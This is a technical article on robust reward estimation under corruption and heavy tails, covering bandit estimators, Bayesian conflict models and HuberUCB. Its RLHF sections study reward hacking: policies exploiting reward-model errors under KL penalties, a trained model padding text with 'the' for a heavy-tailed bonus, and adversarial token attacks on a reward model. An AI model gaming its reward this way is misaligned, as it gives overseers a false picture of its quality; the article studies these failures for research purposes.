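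$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \varepsilon M-B$$

which grows without limit as the jackpot grows. The argument also runs in the other direction. If an estimate stays within a fixed distance of εM for every M, a corrupter can push it as high as it likes by writing large enough numbers over the same share of readings. The breakdown point therefore has a second meaning for rewards. When jackpots make up a smaller share of the readings than the breakdown point, the estimate cannot keep up with their size.

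A bounded estimate can still be high enough to lead to the right choice. With a cutoff of 199, Huber's estimate of 2 correctly favors the second machine if the 500s are real. But the estimate would also be 2 if the jackpots paid 50,000 and a pull were worth 500 on average, so a learner with that cutoff would prefer a machine paying a steady 3.

For a jackpot of fixed size, moving the cutoff reduces the error if the reward is false and increases it if the reward is real, or the reverse. Huber's estimate is too high by β/99 if the 500 is false, and too low by 5 − β/99 if it is real and represents the machine's true rate. These errors always add up to 5, so a cutoff of 247.5, about five standard deviations, makes both equal to 2.5, the unavoidable worst-case error for this machine. The choice of machine changes at a cutoff of 99.

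### Discarding a fixed number or a fixed share

Statisticians also use these estimators when every reading is genuine. If all we know is that the variance σ² is finite, the mean's guaranteed error grows quickly as we require more certainty. In Lugosi and Mendelson's survey, the bound for the mean at a failure risk of δ is σ/√(nδ), or about 32σ/√n when δ is one in a thousand. At the same risk, the bound is about 15σ/√n for median-of-means and about 4σ/√n for Catoni's estimator.

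This protection doesn't have to hide jackpots in the long run, because it requires discarding only a fixed number of readings. Oliveira and colleagues recommend dropping

$$k=\lfloor\varepsilon n\rfloor+\lceil\log(4/\delta)\rceil$$

readings from each end. The second term guards against an unlucky sample and is 5 for 95 per cent confidence, however long the list. The first term guards against corruption and grows with the list.

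Suppose 10,000 pulls of the second machine include 100 readings of 500. A learner that assumes no corruption sets ε to 0 and drops five readings from each end. Its estimate is 4.75, and more pulls will bring it closer to 5. A learner that allows for 1 per cent corruption drops 105 readings from each end, so its estimate is 0. More pulls won't change that estimate, because the share of readings dropped from each end stays at least as large as the share of jackpots.

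The block length in median-of-means involves the same choice. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves a general error bound that requires more than 2εn blocks, so that bad readings cannot reach half of them. At 1 per cent contamination, each block then has fewer than 50 readings. But if real jackpots come once in 100 pulls, a block needs at least 69 readings before it is more likely than not to contain one, so blocks that meet the requirement are too short for the median to register the jackpots. With enough blocks of 100 readings, the estimate would be 5, whether the 500s were real or false.

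### The bias on skewed rewards

If the true rewards are spread symmetrically around their mean, discounting both tails equally does not shift the estimate on average. Jackpots skew the distribution, giving it one long tail, and discounting that tail pulls the estimate towards the bulk of the readings. This bias does not shrink as the learner collects more data.

Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, bound this bias for Huber's estimator. Let Y be a true reward with mean μ, and let H be the value that Huber's estimate approaches with unlimited clean data. If the qth moment is finite for some q of at least 2, and β is more than three standard deviations, then

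$$|\mu-H|\ \le\ \frac{2\,\mathbb E|Y-\mu|^q}{(q-1)\,\beta^{\,q-1}}$$

For q = 2 the bound is 2σ²/β, so doubling the cutoff halves it. At a cutoff of four standard deviations the bound is σ/2, or about 25 for the second machine with real jackpots. That is about eight times the actual bias, which is about 3. Bounds from higher moments fall faster as β grows, but they don't help in this case. Rare jackpots make the fourth moment so large that its bound is about 51.

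Basu and colleagues also simulated skewed rewards where the arm with the highest mean did not have the highest median. The three arms had mean rewards of about 0.44, 0.62 and 0.95, but their medians were 0.41, 0.58 and 0.49. A learner that ranks arms by their medians would choose the second arm and earn about 0.33 less per pull, on average, than if it chose the third, even with no corruption. Basu and colleagues' own learner did best with cutoffs of around four to five standard deviations. Smaller cutoffs brought the estimate too close to the median.

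Averaging within blocks reduces skewness but does not remove it. In a simulation from *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means*, the median's mean squared error leveled off near 17 because of its bias. The median-of-means with three groups retained enough of this bias to do worse than the plain mean.

For the trimmed mean, Lugosi and Mendelson prove that with probability 1 − δ the error is at most of the order

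$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

The second part shrinks as n grows. The first is the unavoidable error of order σ√ε, which is about 5 for the second machine when its jackpots are real. A trimmed mean that allows for 1 per cent corruption estimates 0 instead of 5, so its error is almost exactly this amount. The constants in the published theorem give a much looser bound, which for large samples allows an error of about 2.8σ, or 141, on a machine that never shows more than 500.

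Against an estimator like Lugosi and Mendelson's, a corrupter who can alter readings can do nearly as much damage as possible either by leaving the data alone or by making the real extremes less extreme, lowering the highest readings or raising the lowest. Lugosi and Mendelson call this rather surprising. It means that hiding real jackpots is about as harmful as any more elaborate scheme. A trimmed mean hides real jackpots by itself when the data are clean but skewed.

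A biased estimate does a learner no harm if it leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies learning from a fixed dataset with heavy-tailed and corrupted rewards. It shows that, given enough data, the learner still finds the best policy if the bias is smaller than the gap between the best action and the second best. When the jackpots are real, the gap between the two machines is 4. Huber's estimator with a cutoff of 199 has a bias of 3 and keeps the ranking, while the trimmed mean has a bias of 5 and reverses it.

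### Precision lost on clean data

Robust estimators also have a drawback when the rewards are symmetric and uncorrupted, although it is usually smaller. If the rewards are Gaussian, the median's variance is π/2 times the mean's in large samples, so the median needs about 57 per cent more readings to be as precise. Lugosi and Mendelson's survey reports the same factor for median-of-means when the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n and the third moment is finite.

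Milder methods need far fewer extra readings. On Gaussian rewards, a 5 per cent trimmed mean needs about 3 per cent more readings than the mean to be equally precise, and Huber's estimator with a cutoff of 1.345 standard deviations needs about 5 per cent more. With a cutoff of four standard deviations, Huber's estimator needs almost no extra readings, because almost no Gaussian reading is that far out.

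These figures help explain why light trimming has a good reputation. Oliveira and colleagues recount that Stigler compared robust estimators on real datasets in 1977 and found that a 10 per cent trimmed mean was often among the best, though a later analysis only partly supported this. Those datasets were historical measurements of physical quantities, where an extreme value is most likely a mistake, so the results are weak evidence about rewards whose largest values may be the ones that matter.

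No single estimator is best for all clean distributions either. De Juan and Mazuelas show that median-of-means is optimal, up to constant factors, for distributions with finite variance and for a class of symmetric distributions that includes heavy-tailed examples. For skewed distributions with light tails, its unavoidable error is of order ε^(2/3), compared with ε√log(1/ε) for the trimmed mean. Ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.046 and 0.021 standard deviations at 1 per cent contamination.

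### Choosing the cutoff

A large cutoff gives false readings more pull and a small one increases the bias on skewed rewards. The bounds of Basu and colleagues make it possible to balance the two. With many readings, and most true rewards well within the cutoff, the error is at most about

$$2\beta\varepsilon+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

where the first term comes from corruption and the second from skewness. The sum is smallest when β = σ/√ε, where it equals 4σ√ε. At 1 per cent contamination, this means a cutoff of ten standard deviations. The exact calculation for the second machine gave five, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it does show how sensitive the error is to bad guesses. Putting ε four times too high or too low raises the bound by a quarter. So does putting σ twice too high or too low.

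Advice for heavy-tailed data can be dangerous when some readings are corrupt. Basu and colleagues note that a cutoff of about σ√n suits genuine heavy-tailed data because it lets the bias vanish as the sample grows. For the 100 readings in the example, that cutoff is 497, which is large enough to make Huber's estimator equal to the mean. For 10,000 readings, it would be almost 5,000. With corruption, the cutoff has to stay bounded as the sample grows.

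The bigger difficulty is that σ refers to the true rewards, which the learner does not see separately. If the 500s are false, the true rewards never vary, so σ and the 4σ cutoff are both 0. Huber's estimator then becomes the median, and the learner picks the steady machine. If the 500s are real, σ is 49.7, the cutoff is 199, and the learner picks the second machine. A learner given σ makes the right choice in both cases, but only because knowing σ is enough to know whether the jackpots are real.

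Estimating σ from the readings loses this advantage. For 99 zeros and one 500, the ordinary standard deviation is 49.7 in both cases. Basu and colleagues recommend a robust alternative such as the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the readings from their median, which is 0 in both cases. The learner's choice depends on which measure of spread its designer picked, and the designer cannot tell from the readings which one is appropriate.

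Catoni's estimator has the same problem, since α depends on σ. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) calls the parameter inconvenient to choose when the variance is unknown, and also analyzes a self-normalized version. According to Lugosi and Mendelson's survey, an upper limit on the variance can replace the variance itself, though this widens the error bound, and Lepski's method can select α from the data. Zuo considers dividing the readings by their median absolute deviation, but notes that this invalidates Catoni's original proof. These methods were all designed for genuine readings and cannot distinguish a false 500 from a real one.

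The contamination fraction is even harder to estimate. One heuristic Basu and colleagues mention is to count the readings far outside the middle half of the data. They object that this assumes errors lie outside the bulk, while their model allows errors anywhere. The heuristic would also count every real jackpot as an error.

Lugosi and Mendelson show that the trimmed mean needs only an upper limit on ε, which replaces ε in the error bound. But if the limit is too high, the learner can discard real jackpots. With a perfect sensor, a learner that allows for 1 per cent corruption discards every real 500 and loses 4 per pull for as long as it plays. If the limit is too low, false jackpots can remain after trimming. Suppose 100 readings in 10,000 are false and the learner allows for only half a per cent. It drops 55 readings from each end, which leaves 45 false jackpots and an estimate of about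 2.3, so the learner chooses a worthless machine. Oliveira and colleagues leave open whether a trimming rule can achieve their guarantee when ε is unknown.

Basu and colleagues' theory requires a cutoff above four standard deviations, but in their main simulations they used 0.1, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations for three families of rewards. They remark that the smallest of these seemed to work better. Small cutoffs worked well in those tests, where the corruption was severe, but much larger ones worked better for the skewed, uncorrupted arms described earlier.

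### Why proofs cover less corruption than the breakdown point

Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of 1/2, but Basu and colleagues prove their error bound only for contamination rates below 1/5. They compare this limit with 1/400 in Dalalyan and Thompson and 1/768 in Lecué and Lerasle. Both of those papers study regression, which is harder than estimating one mean. A sensor that misfires once in 100 pulls has an error rate above both smaller limits.

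The two differ partly because an estimator breaks down only when its error can grow without bound, whereas an error guarantee requires the estimate to stay near the true mean. If the true rewards are all 0 and a share ε of the readings is false and very large, Huber's estimate is βε/(1 − ε). With a cutoff β of 199, this is about 2 at 1 per cent contamination, 50 at 20 per cent and 191 at 49 per cent. The estimate has not broken down in any of these cases, but it always ranks a machine that pays 0 above one that pays 1.

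The rest comes from the proofs. Basu and colleagues need the share of true rewards within half a cutoff of their mean to exceed 5ε. That share is at most 1, so ε must be below 1/5. Lugosi and Mendelson discard at least 8ε from each end instead of ε, as a safety margin for cutoffs that come from corrupted readings. The lower cutoff stays below the upper one only if 8ε is less than 1/2, so Zuo puts the limit at 6.25 per cent. Maity and Mitra, who use a similar estimator for Q-learning, give a looser limit of 1/8 on a slightly inflated version of ε, because they require only that the discarded share be less than 1.

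Newer proofs have raised the limits considerably, so a small proven tolerance is weak evidence that an estimator fails just above it. For large samples, Oliveira and colleagues' guarantee for the trimmed mean covers any ε below 1/2, though its constant depends on how close ε is to 1/2. De Juan and Mazuelas prove a limit of 0.4 for median-of-means and cite 0.36 for a Catoni-type estimator. The Catoni-type result must be for a bounded ψ, because a single reading can move the unbounded version's estimate any distance.

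A guarantee that holds under large contamination can also be weaker than it seems. At a contamination of ε = 0.4, de Juan and Mazuelas' rule uses as many blocks as readings, so each block holds one reading and the estimator is the median of the readings. The median of any distribution is within one standard deviation σ of its mean, so a guarantee of order σ√ε is easy to meet when ε is this large.

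## What theory says when the tails of value and error are compared

A fixed cutoff limits every extreme reading in the same way. Instead of using a cutoff, a Bayesian learner starts with one distribution for true values and another for errors, which together determine how much of an extreme reading it believes.

Write the observed reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The distribution that the learner assigns to V before seeing anything is its prior. After a reading of u, the probability of each value v becomes proportional to

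$$f_V(v)\,f_X(u-v)$$

The posterior density of the value v given u is proportional to the prior density of v times the density of the error that would turn v into u. If u is huge, the value, the error or both must be huge, and which explanation is more likely depends on how quickly the two densities fall in their tails.

### The same reading, believed or dismissed

Suppose first that true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that errors follow a Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²). Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The most probable value after a reading of u solves

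$$v=\frac{2(u-v)}{1+(u-v)^2}$$

The right-hand side never exceeds 1, so the estimate doesn't either. The estimate reaches 1 when the reading is 2, then falls as the reading grows. At a reading of 500, it is 0.004, almost the same as the prior estimate.

If values are instead Cauchy and errors are normal, the calculation is the same with V and X exchanged. The estimated error is then 0.004, so the learner attributes 499.996 of the 500 to value.

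| Reading | Both normal | Normal value, Cauchy error | Cauchy value, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 4.58 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 9.80 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.004 | 499.996 |

The three models agree exactly at a reading of 2, so comparing them at moderate readings reveals little about how much they differ at extreme ones. *Bayesian surprise* (2017) derives the limits in the last two columns, where the learner rejects the source with the heavier tail.

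The compromise in the first column is hard to defend. After a reading of 500, that learner is nearly certain that the value and the error were both within a few units of 250, although it had considered a value or an error that large practically impossible. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on conflicts between sources of information. They object that such a compromise contradicts both sources, and find that heavy-tailed models usually follow one source and gradually reject the other.

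*Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces the idea to de Finetti, who observed the effect in 1961, and to Lindley, who suggested heavy tails as a remedy in 1968. In 1973 Dawid gave conditions under which the posterior ignores a sufficiently distant outlier, and in 1979 O'Hagan gave others that are easier to check. By the same mathematics, a learner can reject its prior in favor of the data. *Conflicting information and location parameter inference* (Desgagné and Angers, 2007) proves a general version for any number of readings. With a single reading, the posterior converges to the source with the lighter tail, provided the other tail is heavy enough. The main requirement is that f(z + h)/f(z) approaches 1 far out in the tail for every fixed shift h. Student's t distributions meet this requirement, but the normal distribution does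 not.

That proviso excludes some priors whose tails might seem heavy enough. Kumar and Magnus (2013), in *A characterization of Bayesian robustness for a normal location parameter*, point out that with normal errors and a Laplace prior, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, the gap between reading and estimate does not shrink to zero as the reading grows. If both distributions have a scale of 1, the gap approaches 1. A learner with this prior would still estimate about 499 from a reading of 500, so the gap hardly affects a choice between machines.

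### When both tails are heavy

If value and error are both Cauchy, the posterior has two equal peaks, one near 0 and one near the reading. After a reading of 500 the average is again 250, but a value near 250 is about 16,000 times less probable than one near 0. The learner now assigns equal chances to the jackpot being real or false. If it does this for every 500 from the second machine, it will estimate that machine's worth at 2.5 per pull, which is more than the steady one's.

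When the tails differ, the odds that a huge reading is real are roughly the ratio of the two densities at that point. Suppose true rewards exceed v with probability 1/v³, and one reading in 100 carries an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x². The densities at u are about 3/u⁴ for a real reward and 0.02/u³ for a false one, so the odds are

$$\frac{3/u^4}{0.02/u^3}=\frac{150}{u}$$

A reading of 50 is then about three times as likely to be real as false. At 150 the odds are even, at 500 the chance of a real jackpot is still about 23 per cent, and at 1,500 the odds are ten to one against. Because the error has the heavier tail, large enough readings are more likely to be false than real, but errors are so rare that this takes a reading in the hundreds. The limit theorems describe only sufficiently large readings, and a learner's largest rewards may be well below that size.

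O'Hagan called the exponent in such a density its credence, so the true rewards here have a credence of 4 and the errors have a credence of 3. Andrade and O'Hagan explain that a source's variance determines its weight when sources agree, but credence determines which source prevails when they conflict.

When readings agree, their credences add up. Suppose a machine always pays the same amount, the prior has credence 5, and the errors have credence 2 and are independent from pull to pull. One huge reading has credence 2, and two that agree have a combined credence of 4, so the learner dismisses them if they are far enough from the prior. A third raises the total to 6, above the prior's 5, and the learner gives up its prior instead. A normal prior has infinite credence, so in the limit no fixed number of such readings would be enough. Desgagné and Angers show that if all sources have the same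 kind of tail, the posterior can reject nearly half of them, such as five of the eleven sources when there are ten expert forecasts and a prior. Both results require independent errors.

Rejection is also incomplete when the learner doesn't know how widely its readings spread. Andrade and O’Hagan prove that an outlier then still affects the estimated spread, no matter how distant it is. For example, suppose the prior for the spread is a gamma distribution with mean 4 and variance 4, and the readings have the tails of a t distribution with two degrees of freedom. As a single outlier grows, it raises the estimated spread from 4 to a limit of 6.

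These theorems cover simple models. O'Hagan and Pericchi concluded in 2012 that the results did not begin to address models as complex as those in routine use. Gagnon (2021) has since studied heavy-tailed priors in regression.

### Selecting for high readings

A learner in training interprets the readings it gets and also moves toward whatever scores highly, so the average value of the highest-scoring options matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this for language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

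A simple model of optimization keeps only the answers whose observed reward U is at least a threshold t, and tracks their average true value, E[V | U ≥ t], as t rises. Two theorems about this average assume that errors are independent of true value.

In the first case, the error X is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a huge sum, almost always just one of them is huge. The tail of the true value V must also be lighter than that of X by somewhat more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, extreme selection brings the average true value of the selected answers back to the average of all answers. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) uses the same class of distributions for Bayesian conflicts.

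In the second theorem, the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit. The average true value of the selected answers then grows without bound.

Suppose the true value of an answer follows a standard normal distribution, and an answer is selected when its value plus error exceeds 10. If the error is also standard normal, the selected answers have an average value of about 5.1. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x², the average is about 0.2, and raising the threshold to 100 lowers it to 0.02. The averages differ because a higher value greatly improves an answer's chance of selection under normal errors but only slightly under heavy-tailed ones. An answer with value 2 needs an error above 8 to be selected, while one with value 0 needs an error above 10. The smaller error is about 80 million times as likely as the larger one under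 the normal distribution, but only 1.6 times as likely under the heavy-tailed one.

Moderate selection can help even when extreme selection does not. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest observed reward, for N up to 65,536. They set the standard deviation of true value to twice that of the error whenever the error's standard deviation was defined. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen answer kept rising. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it rose at first, then in five of six cases began to fall once N reached the hundreds or thousands. With Lévy-distributed errors, which have even heavier tails, selection never produced a noticeable gain.

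### What a KL penalty permits

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to people's judgments scores the answers. To keep the trained model from exploiting mistakes in the scoring, they penalize its distance from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of an answer:

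$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed, a policy (a rule for producing answers) can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. They construct such a policy by making answers that score above a threshold t slightly more common and letting t grow.

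Suppose the base model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³, which gives them a mean of 1.5. Rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in 150 answers has a mean reward of about 11.5 and a KL divergence of 0.10. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 150,000 answers has the same mean, with a divergence of only 0.0002. If rewards were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0002 could raise the mean by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

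If true value is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the base model can hardly raise it above the base model's level. If the error is heavy-tailed, the reward can still rise, but almost the entire gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They extend the proof from distributions of numbers to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

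The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence grow together, which may allow true value to grow as well. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. In their demonstration, they trained a one-billion-parameter model with a target of 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as true value and added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The text was still reasonable midway through training, but later the model filled its answers with "the" as the observed reward passed a billion. They acknowledge that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

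Clipping works because a bounded reward has no heavy tail, but it would hide real jackpots. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, a large gain or loss would count the same as an enormous one.

### When error depends on value

With light tails and independent errors, optimizing the reward under a KL penalty raises true value. The best policy under a penalty of strength β weights the base probability of each answer by e^(U/β), where the reward U is the sum of true value V and error X. This weight equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so true value improves exactly as if the reward had no error. When V is standard normal under the base policy, its average under the best policy is 1/β, which grows without limit as the developer relaxes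 the penalty.

Without independence, light tails are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero for every value. But the easiest way to reach a high observed reward is to have a mediocre answer with a large error, since such errors are far more common than equally large true values. The selected answers then come almost entirely from the range between −1 and 1. (The paper gives 0 as the limit of their average value. It should be 1, because a value near the top of the range needs a smaller error, but it stays bounded either way.)

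The independence assumption probably fails in practice. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance eventually declines as training raises a reward model's score. Kwa and colleagues found no heavy tails in the reward models they examined, so they suspect that errors in the earlier experiments depended on value. Comparing tails is of little use against a verifier that passes any answer using one particular trick. Its errors also depend on value, because the trick replaces the work that would have made the answer good.

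### What tails reward models have

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the written texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, which is very little reward for that much divergence.

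Those models are old, but newer ones behave similarly on ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were built for. They also trained a model, under a KL penalty, to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with token sequences that did not have to mean anything. The upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. A tail can be heavier than normal without being heavy in the strict sense, but the result shows that the tail depends on what the learner is doing. A learner that seeks high scores will encounter errors that a sample from the base model does not include.

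### Rényi divergence

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Because of the power α, the Rényi divergence is large when a policy makes a very rare answer less rare. In the example with tail 1/x³, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 10.7 for the policy that exceeds 1,000 once in 150 answers, and it rises to 17.6 for the policy that exceeds a million once in 150,000 answers. The KL divergence falls from 0.10 to 0.0002 between the same two policies.

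Their theorem assumes that rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than exp(−(x/K)^θ), for some scale K and some positive θ. A θ below 1 allows heavy tails. The gain in average reward over the base model is then at most

$$C\left(2^{1/\theta}\bigl[D_\alpha+c\bigr]^{1/\theta}+2\right)$$

where C measures the spread of the rewards and c depends only on α and θ. A fixed Rényi budget therefore rules out unlimited reward. The bound is loose, though. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2 it still allows a gain of about 9C or more when the divergence is zero and the policy has not changed at all.

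This theorem does not apply to power-law tails such as 1/x³, which are too heavy. For α = 2, the older Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to σ√(e^(D₂) − 1) for any rewards with a finite standard deviation σ. In the example, σ is about 0.87, so a gain of 10 requires a divergence of at least 4.9. If the variance is infinite, even an order-2 penalty can permit unlimited reward.

The two penalties also lead to different policies. The best policy under a KL constraint weights answers by an exponential function of their reward. Under a Rényi constraint of order 2, it weights them in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get zero weight. With a threshold of 0, an answer that scores 500 gets 500 times the weight of one that scores 1. With an exponential weight of e^(U/10), where U is the reward, it gets about 5 × 10²¹ times the weight.

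The theorem limits the rise in observed reward, whether that reward is real or false, and the penalty depends only on the probabilities of the answers. Making answers with rewards above 1,000 more common incurs the same penalty if they are real jackpots as if they are errors, so a Rényi penalty slows the discovery of rare successes as much as it slows cheating.

A limit on observed reward doesn't ensure any gain in true value either. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the reward of best-of-n selection grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), and conclude that this method avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But errors whose tails fall like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1 are subexponential, so Kwa and colleagues' first selection theorem applies. If true value is light-tailed, strong selection returns its average to its starting level, even though observed reward grows slowly.

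The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model and used a stronger reward model's scores as a stand-in for true value. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. At the 8th power, a score of 3 became 6,561, while a score of 1 stayed the same. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but generally rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The attack on Skywork-Reward-V2 showed the same difference between the penalties.

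Part of the difference may come from a stronger penalty overall. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a policy's Rényi divergence is never smaller than its KL divergence when α exceeds 1. Runs with larger KL coefficients would help separate the two effects. The stand-in for true value is also a reward model, with its own errors.

### Whether the learner can tell which tail is heavier

A learner cannot tell from the rewards alone whether value or error has the heavier tail. In both examples that pair a normal with a Cauchy distribution, the observed reward is the sum of one independent variable of each kind, so its distribution is the same. Yet the learner should dismiss a reading of 500 if the error is Cauchy and believe it if the value is.

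If observed rewards are light-tailed, the error very probably is too. Kwa and colleagues note that a heavy-tailed value and a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel out, but they consider this unusual. If observed rewards are heavy-tailed, then value, error or both are heavy-tailed. To find out which, the learner needs evidence other than the rewards, such as the verifier's scores on answers of known quality, though these cover only the kinds of answer that someone thought to include.

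### Estimating the thickness of a tail

For power-law tails, where the probability of exceeding x falls like 1/x^a, the standard tool is the Hill estimator. It sorts the readings from largest to smallest as y₁, y₂ and so on, and uses the top k:

$$H_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{y_i}{y_{k+1}}$$

H estimates 1/a, so a larger H means a heavier tail. Users plot H for many values of k and look for a range where it stays stable. Kwa and colleagues saw values around 0.20 for Starling's highest scores on random tokens, which would correspond to an exponent of 5, but the plot fluctuated elsewhere. The plot never stabilized for the texts written by Llama, which they took as a lack of evidence for a heavy tail. H is also harder to interpret for reward models, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary and adding a constant to every score changes H.

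The estimator relies on the readings that are most suspect. With 10,000 readings whose true exponent is 4, and k set to 100, H should be about 0.25. Suppose five randomly chosen readings, or one in 2,000, are each changed to 500. The top 100 start at about 3.2, so each false reading contributes log(500/3.2), or about 5, while a typical real one contributes 0.25. H rises to 0.49, and the estimated exponent falls from 4 to about 2, the boundary at which the variance becomes infinite. If each false reading were five million instead of 500, the estimated exponent would be close to 1.

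A corrupter can also make a heavy tail look light. Lowering the top 100 readings to the level of the 101st makes every logarithm in H zero, so H is zero too.

Trimmed versions leave out the highest readings. The Hill estimator is also the average of i × log(yᵢ/yᵢ₊₁) over the ranks i from 1 to k, and for an exact power law each of these terms averages 1/a. The first m terms can therefore be dropped without introducing a bias:

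$$H_{m,k}=\frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{k} i\,\log\frac{y_i}{y_{i+1}}$$

On clean data, dropping five terms out of 100 increases the sampling error only from 10 per cent of the estimate to 10.3 per cent. On corrupted data, the result depends on which real readings the false ones replaced. If they overwrote the five highest, the remaining terms are unchanged and the estimate is again about 0.25. If they overwrote random readings, as in the example, every real extreme has moved down five ranks and its term is too large. H is then near 0.32, for an exponent of about 3.1. Deleting the five readings and applying the ordinary formula to the rest would be correct in that case, but on clean data it would make the tail look too light, with an H of about 0.21. The user therefore has to know how many readings to drop and how the false ones got there.

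A trimmed estimate describes the rewards somewhat below the top and extends that pattern upward. With an exponent of 4, the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains any reading above 500 is less than one in a million, so five readings of 500 almost certainly came from a different process than the others. That process could be a faulty sensor or a rare jackpot unrelated to the machine's ordinary payouts.

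## Theory and simulation of learners that choose their own data

The estimators described so far work on readings already collected. A learner that chooses its own actions also determines which readings it gets. If it wrongly dismisses an arm, it stops receiving the readings that could correct the mistake.

Suppose a learner pulls each of the two machines 100 times and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average. If the 500s are real, there is a 37 per cent chance that none appears in the second machine's first 100 pulls. The learner then pulls only the steady machine and earns 4 less per pull on average. A lucky start does no lasting harm, because if three jackpots appear in the first 100 pulls, the average is 15, but the learner keeps pulling and the average falls towards 5. This asymmetry puts rare jackpots at a disadvantage even when every reading is correct. The learner would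 need 459 pulls of the second machine to bring the risk of seeing no jackpot below 1 per cent. If the sensor is faulty, extra pulls only add more false 500s at the same rate.

### HuberUCB

The usual protection against dismissing an arm too early is an upper confidence bound (UCB). The learner adds a bonus to each arm's estimate, larger for arms with few readings, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Basu and colleagues combine this idea with Huber's estimator. Their motivating case is a beekeeper who chooses between treatments for parasitic mites and counts the dead mites by hand. In one published dataset the counts averaged about 100 with a standard deviation above 200, whereas a simple model of random counts gives 10. The counts alone do not show how much of that spread is real and how much comes from miscounting.

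Their algorithm, HuberUCB, scores every arm in each round t. For an arm with s readings it first computes Huber's estimate, with a cutoff β of at least four standard deviations. It then adds b, a limit on the estimator's bias such as 2σ²/β, and a margin for sampling error and corruption:

$$r=\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\ell/s}+\beta\ell/(3s)+2\beta\bar\varepsilon\sqrt{\ell/s}+2\beta\varepsilon}{p-\sqrt{\ell/(2s)}-\varepsilon},\qquad \ell=2\log t$$

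Here p is the share of true rewards within half a cutoff of their mean, and ε̄ depends only on ε (about 0.46 when ε is 1 per cent). An arm with too few readings gets an infinite bonus, so the learner has to pull it. Otherwise the learner pulls the arm with the highest score, records the reading and repeats the process.

The infinite bonus forces early exploration, which Basu and colleagues consider unavoidable for their method because a handful of readings can't give a robust estimate very high confidence. In round t, HuberUCB uses a failure probability of 1/t², which is one in 100 million when t is 10,000. If 1 per cent of readings are false, the chance that at least five out of nine are false, enough to control the median, is already slightly higher than that. HuberUCB's own rule is stricter, and by round 10,000 it requires 43 readings per arm if ε is 1 per cent and p is 0.99, and 827 if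 ε is 10 per cent and p is 0.75.

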